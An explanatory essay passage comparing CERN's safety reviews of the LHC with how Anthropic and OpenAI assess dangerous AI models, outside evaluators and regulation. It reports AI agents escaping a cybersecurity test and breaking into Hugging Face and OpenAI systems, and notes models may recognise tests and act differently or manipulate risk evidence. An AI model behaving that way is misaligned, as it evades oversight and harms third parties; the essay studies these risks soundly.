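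CERN's answers met part of the objection. They gave outsiders good grounds for believing the physics, and using several lines of argument made a fatal mistake much less likely. But the critics had asked in 2010 for an assessment by people from several fields with no stake in the result, and CERN's answers did not provide one.

### What the safe years show

The LHC collided protons at up to 8 TeV in its first run and at 13 TeV from 2015 without disaster, but this is strong evidence only against a high risk of immediate disaster. If each year of running had carried a 50 per cent chance of immediate disaster, the chance of getting through ten years would have been about one in a thousand. If the annual risk were one in a million, that chance would have been 99.999 per cent, so ten safe years would be almost as likely as with no risk at all. Surviving the switch-on is weak evidence even against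 Rössler's comparison with Russian roulette, which implied a five-in-six chance of survival.

The collider's record so far is not evidence against a slow disaster, because the effects would not be apparent yet. Johnson notes that if space has just one extra dimension, Giddings and Mangano's figures imply that a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth. The reason to dismiss that possibility is still the evidence from stars.

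Another difficulty is that people looking back will always find a record of survival, whether the risk was large or small, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, that the argument for its safety had neglected this. When they corrected for it, they still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. The white dwarf argument largely avoids this problem, since astronomers on Earth would be alive to notice if distant stars were missing.

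The collider's measurements are more useful evidence than our survival. In 2011 CERN published an addendum on the first collisions of lead nuclei to the LSAG report, saying that the data confirmed the key ingredients of its limit on strangelets. Those measurements could have come out differently without anyone dying, and CERN would then have had to reconsider the limit.

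## How far does the comparison with AI companies hold?

Leggett's 2006 list of global risks included both dangerous physics experiments and computers that surpass humans. The companies now trying to build such computers assess the safety of their own work, as CERN did. Some people in debates about AI safety already see CERN as a model to copy. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reports that they want a similar institution for AI because CERN has helped countries work together and share very expensive equipment. Those reasons are unrelated to how CERN judged the LHC, so the comparison with CERN's safety reviews is a separate analogy, and it may fail in places.

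### Who judges the models

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework for deciding when a model (a trained AI system) is dangerous and what to do about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company sets the danger thresholds itself. One threshold is for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Another is for models that automate AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI seemed to be doubling the pace of progress.

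Anthropic revised the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross it if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but other things are slowing it down just as much. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define. The explanation is reasonable, but the company was changing a threshold that its own models were approaching. In February, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

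Physicists also changed their argument for collider safety. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, they gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider would have enough energy to make a black hole for the foreseeable future, which turned out to be substantially mistaken. Johnson accepts that the change does not make the LHC dangerous. Likewise, a revised threshold does not make an AI model dangerous. But the physicists changed their argument because of new theories that were publicly available.

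Anthropic's own experts assess the models and write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

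Anthropic must send a report to outside reviewers only if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, though the trust can ask for a review of any report. The reviewers have 30 days to comment in public, but they cannot stop anything. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outsider to check whether it followed its own procedures. This check is the part of the policy most like Leggett's scoring of CERN, and it has the same limitation, because a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

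OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. A model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could open new routes, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* it also needs safeguards during development. Who does this work is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

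AI companies do sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions about their own models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days.

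OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model, so this wasn't pure self-criticism. But the rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards. CERN's reviewers never reported bad news, so nobody knows how CERN would have responded to it.

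### What outsiders can check and what they can stop

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run its own tests of Astra's hacking abilities. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI set models with their safeguards off to attack a simulated company network that had no deliberately built-in way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

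AISI points out that these results do not show how the models would behave in public use, with their safeguards on. But people outside OpenAI ran the experiment, and a poor result would have cast doubt on the company's own rating.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has checked Anthropic's judgement about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

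The evidence for the LHC's safety was public, but the public cannot follow much of METR's reasoning about Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

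In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a stake in the industry's success even if it has none in Anthropic's. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

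More companies have promised outside checks. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met White House officials and agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. Auditors also have a reason to please the company that hires them.

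The European Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). In the United States, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a draft bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but neither it nor any rival proposal is law.

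The companies say they want more outside oversight. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, among other things, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to test models before release. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. CERN's critics asked for a similar arrangement in 2010.

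| | The LHC | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the review? | CERN's management; its Council then asked the SPC for an opinion | Mainly the companies |
| Who writes it? | Physicists, mostly CERN's own in 2008 | Company staff; METR and AISI publish separate findings |
| What evidence limits the risk? | Natural collisions and the survival of old stars | Tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models |
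| Does it give a probability? | No overall figure | Anthropic's main claims use words such as "very unlikely"; OpenAI uses two danger levels |
| Who can stop the activity? | CERN and its member states | The companies; the European Commission can restrict access to the EU market |

### Where the comparison breaks down

Cosmic rays had caused collisions like the LHC's many times before it was built, but a new AI model has no track record before its developer first runs it. Developers can still learn from earlier models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues, partly from its experience with previous models, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.)

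But Anthropic also lists the limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. CERN could reason from collisions more violent than its own, but an AI company has to reason from weaker models to stronger ones, which is much less safe.

An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem CERN did not face with white dwarfs or black holes. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations too. Anthropic also warns in its scaling policy that AI systems past the research threshold might do much of the work behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The August report already includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. This review may catch errors, but it can hardly count as independent.

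All this affects how much a better review could achieve. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, nearly all the remaining risk from the collider came from the chance that the safety argument was wrong. With AI, even a sound argument may leave a substantial risk. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a report has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it is sound and 1 in 50 if it is not. The total is

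0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

or about 3 in 1,000. Eliminating the first term would cut this by about a third, and so would halving the chance that the argument is unsound. On these numbers, outside scrutiny is worth a good deal, but so is making the models themselves safer.

AI companies also have commercial interests, and Anthropic accepts that safety work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. CERN had no product to sell, and no other laboratory was about to switch on a comparable machine.

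Competition also gives AI companies an argument for going ahead that CERN could not have used. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a more conditional approach, arguing that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but every competing company can use the same argument to justify continuing.

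Anthropic has not ruled out stopping on its own. It paused the general release of new advanced models in November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But because the pause was the company's own decision, the company can also reverse it.

AI companies have an easier job than CERN in one important respect, because they can test a model many times and can usually study its failures. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI investigated the incident and reported that it had been running the models with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

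OpenAI responded by tightening its controls, pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a kind of training by reward), and starting on a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If the LHC had made a dangerous black hole, nobody could have revised the procedures afterwards. The same would be true of the worst AI failures, so companies can learn from accidents only if the accidents are survivable.

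### Why companies still need to assess themselves

Developers know how they built a model and can watch it throughout its training. They can also act fast, and OpenAI published its warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. An outside body that first had to negotiate for access would probably have taken longer.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for much of what they need. Only OpenAI could give AISI a version of Astra with its safeguards off, and METR needed Anthropic's consent to examine the company's private data. An evaluator who expects to need such access again has a reason not to annoy the company. Many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that build them. Calogero's problem of finding experts with no stake in the result is therefore worse for AI than it was for the LHC, where a physicist at another institution could redo the calculations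 from published data.

Anthropic tries to deal with this in its rules for choosing reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they should not be teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. These conditions are sensible but may leave few qualified candidates, and Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its own trust.
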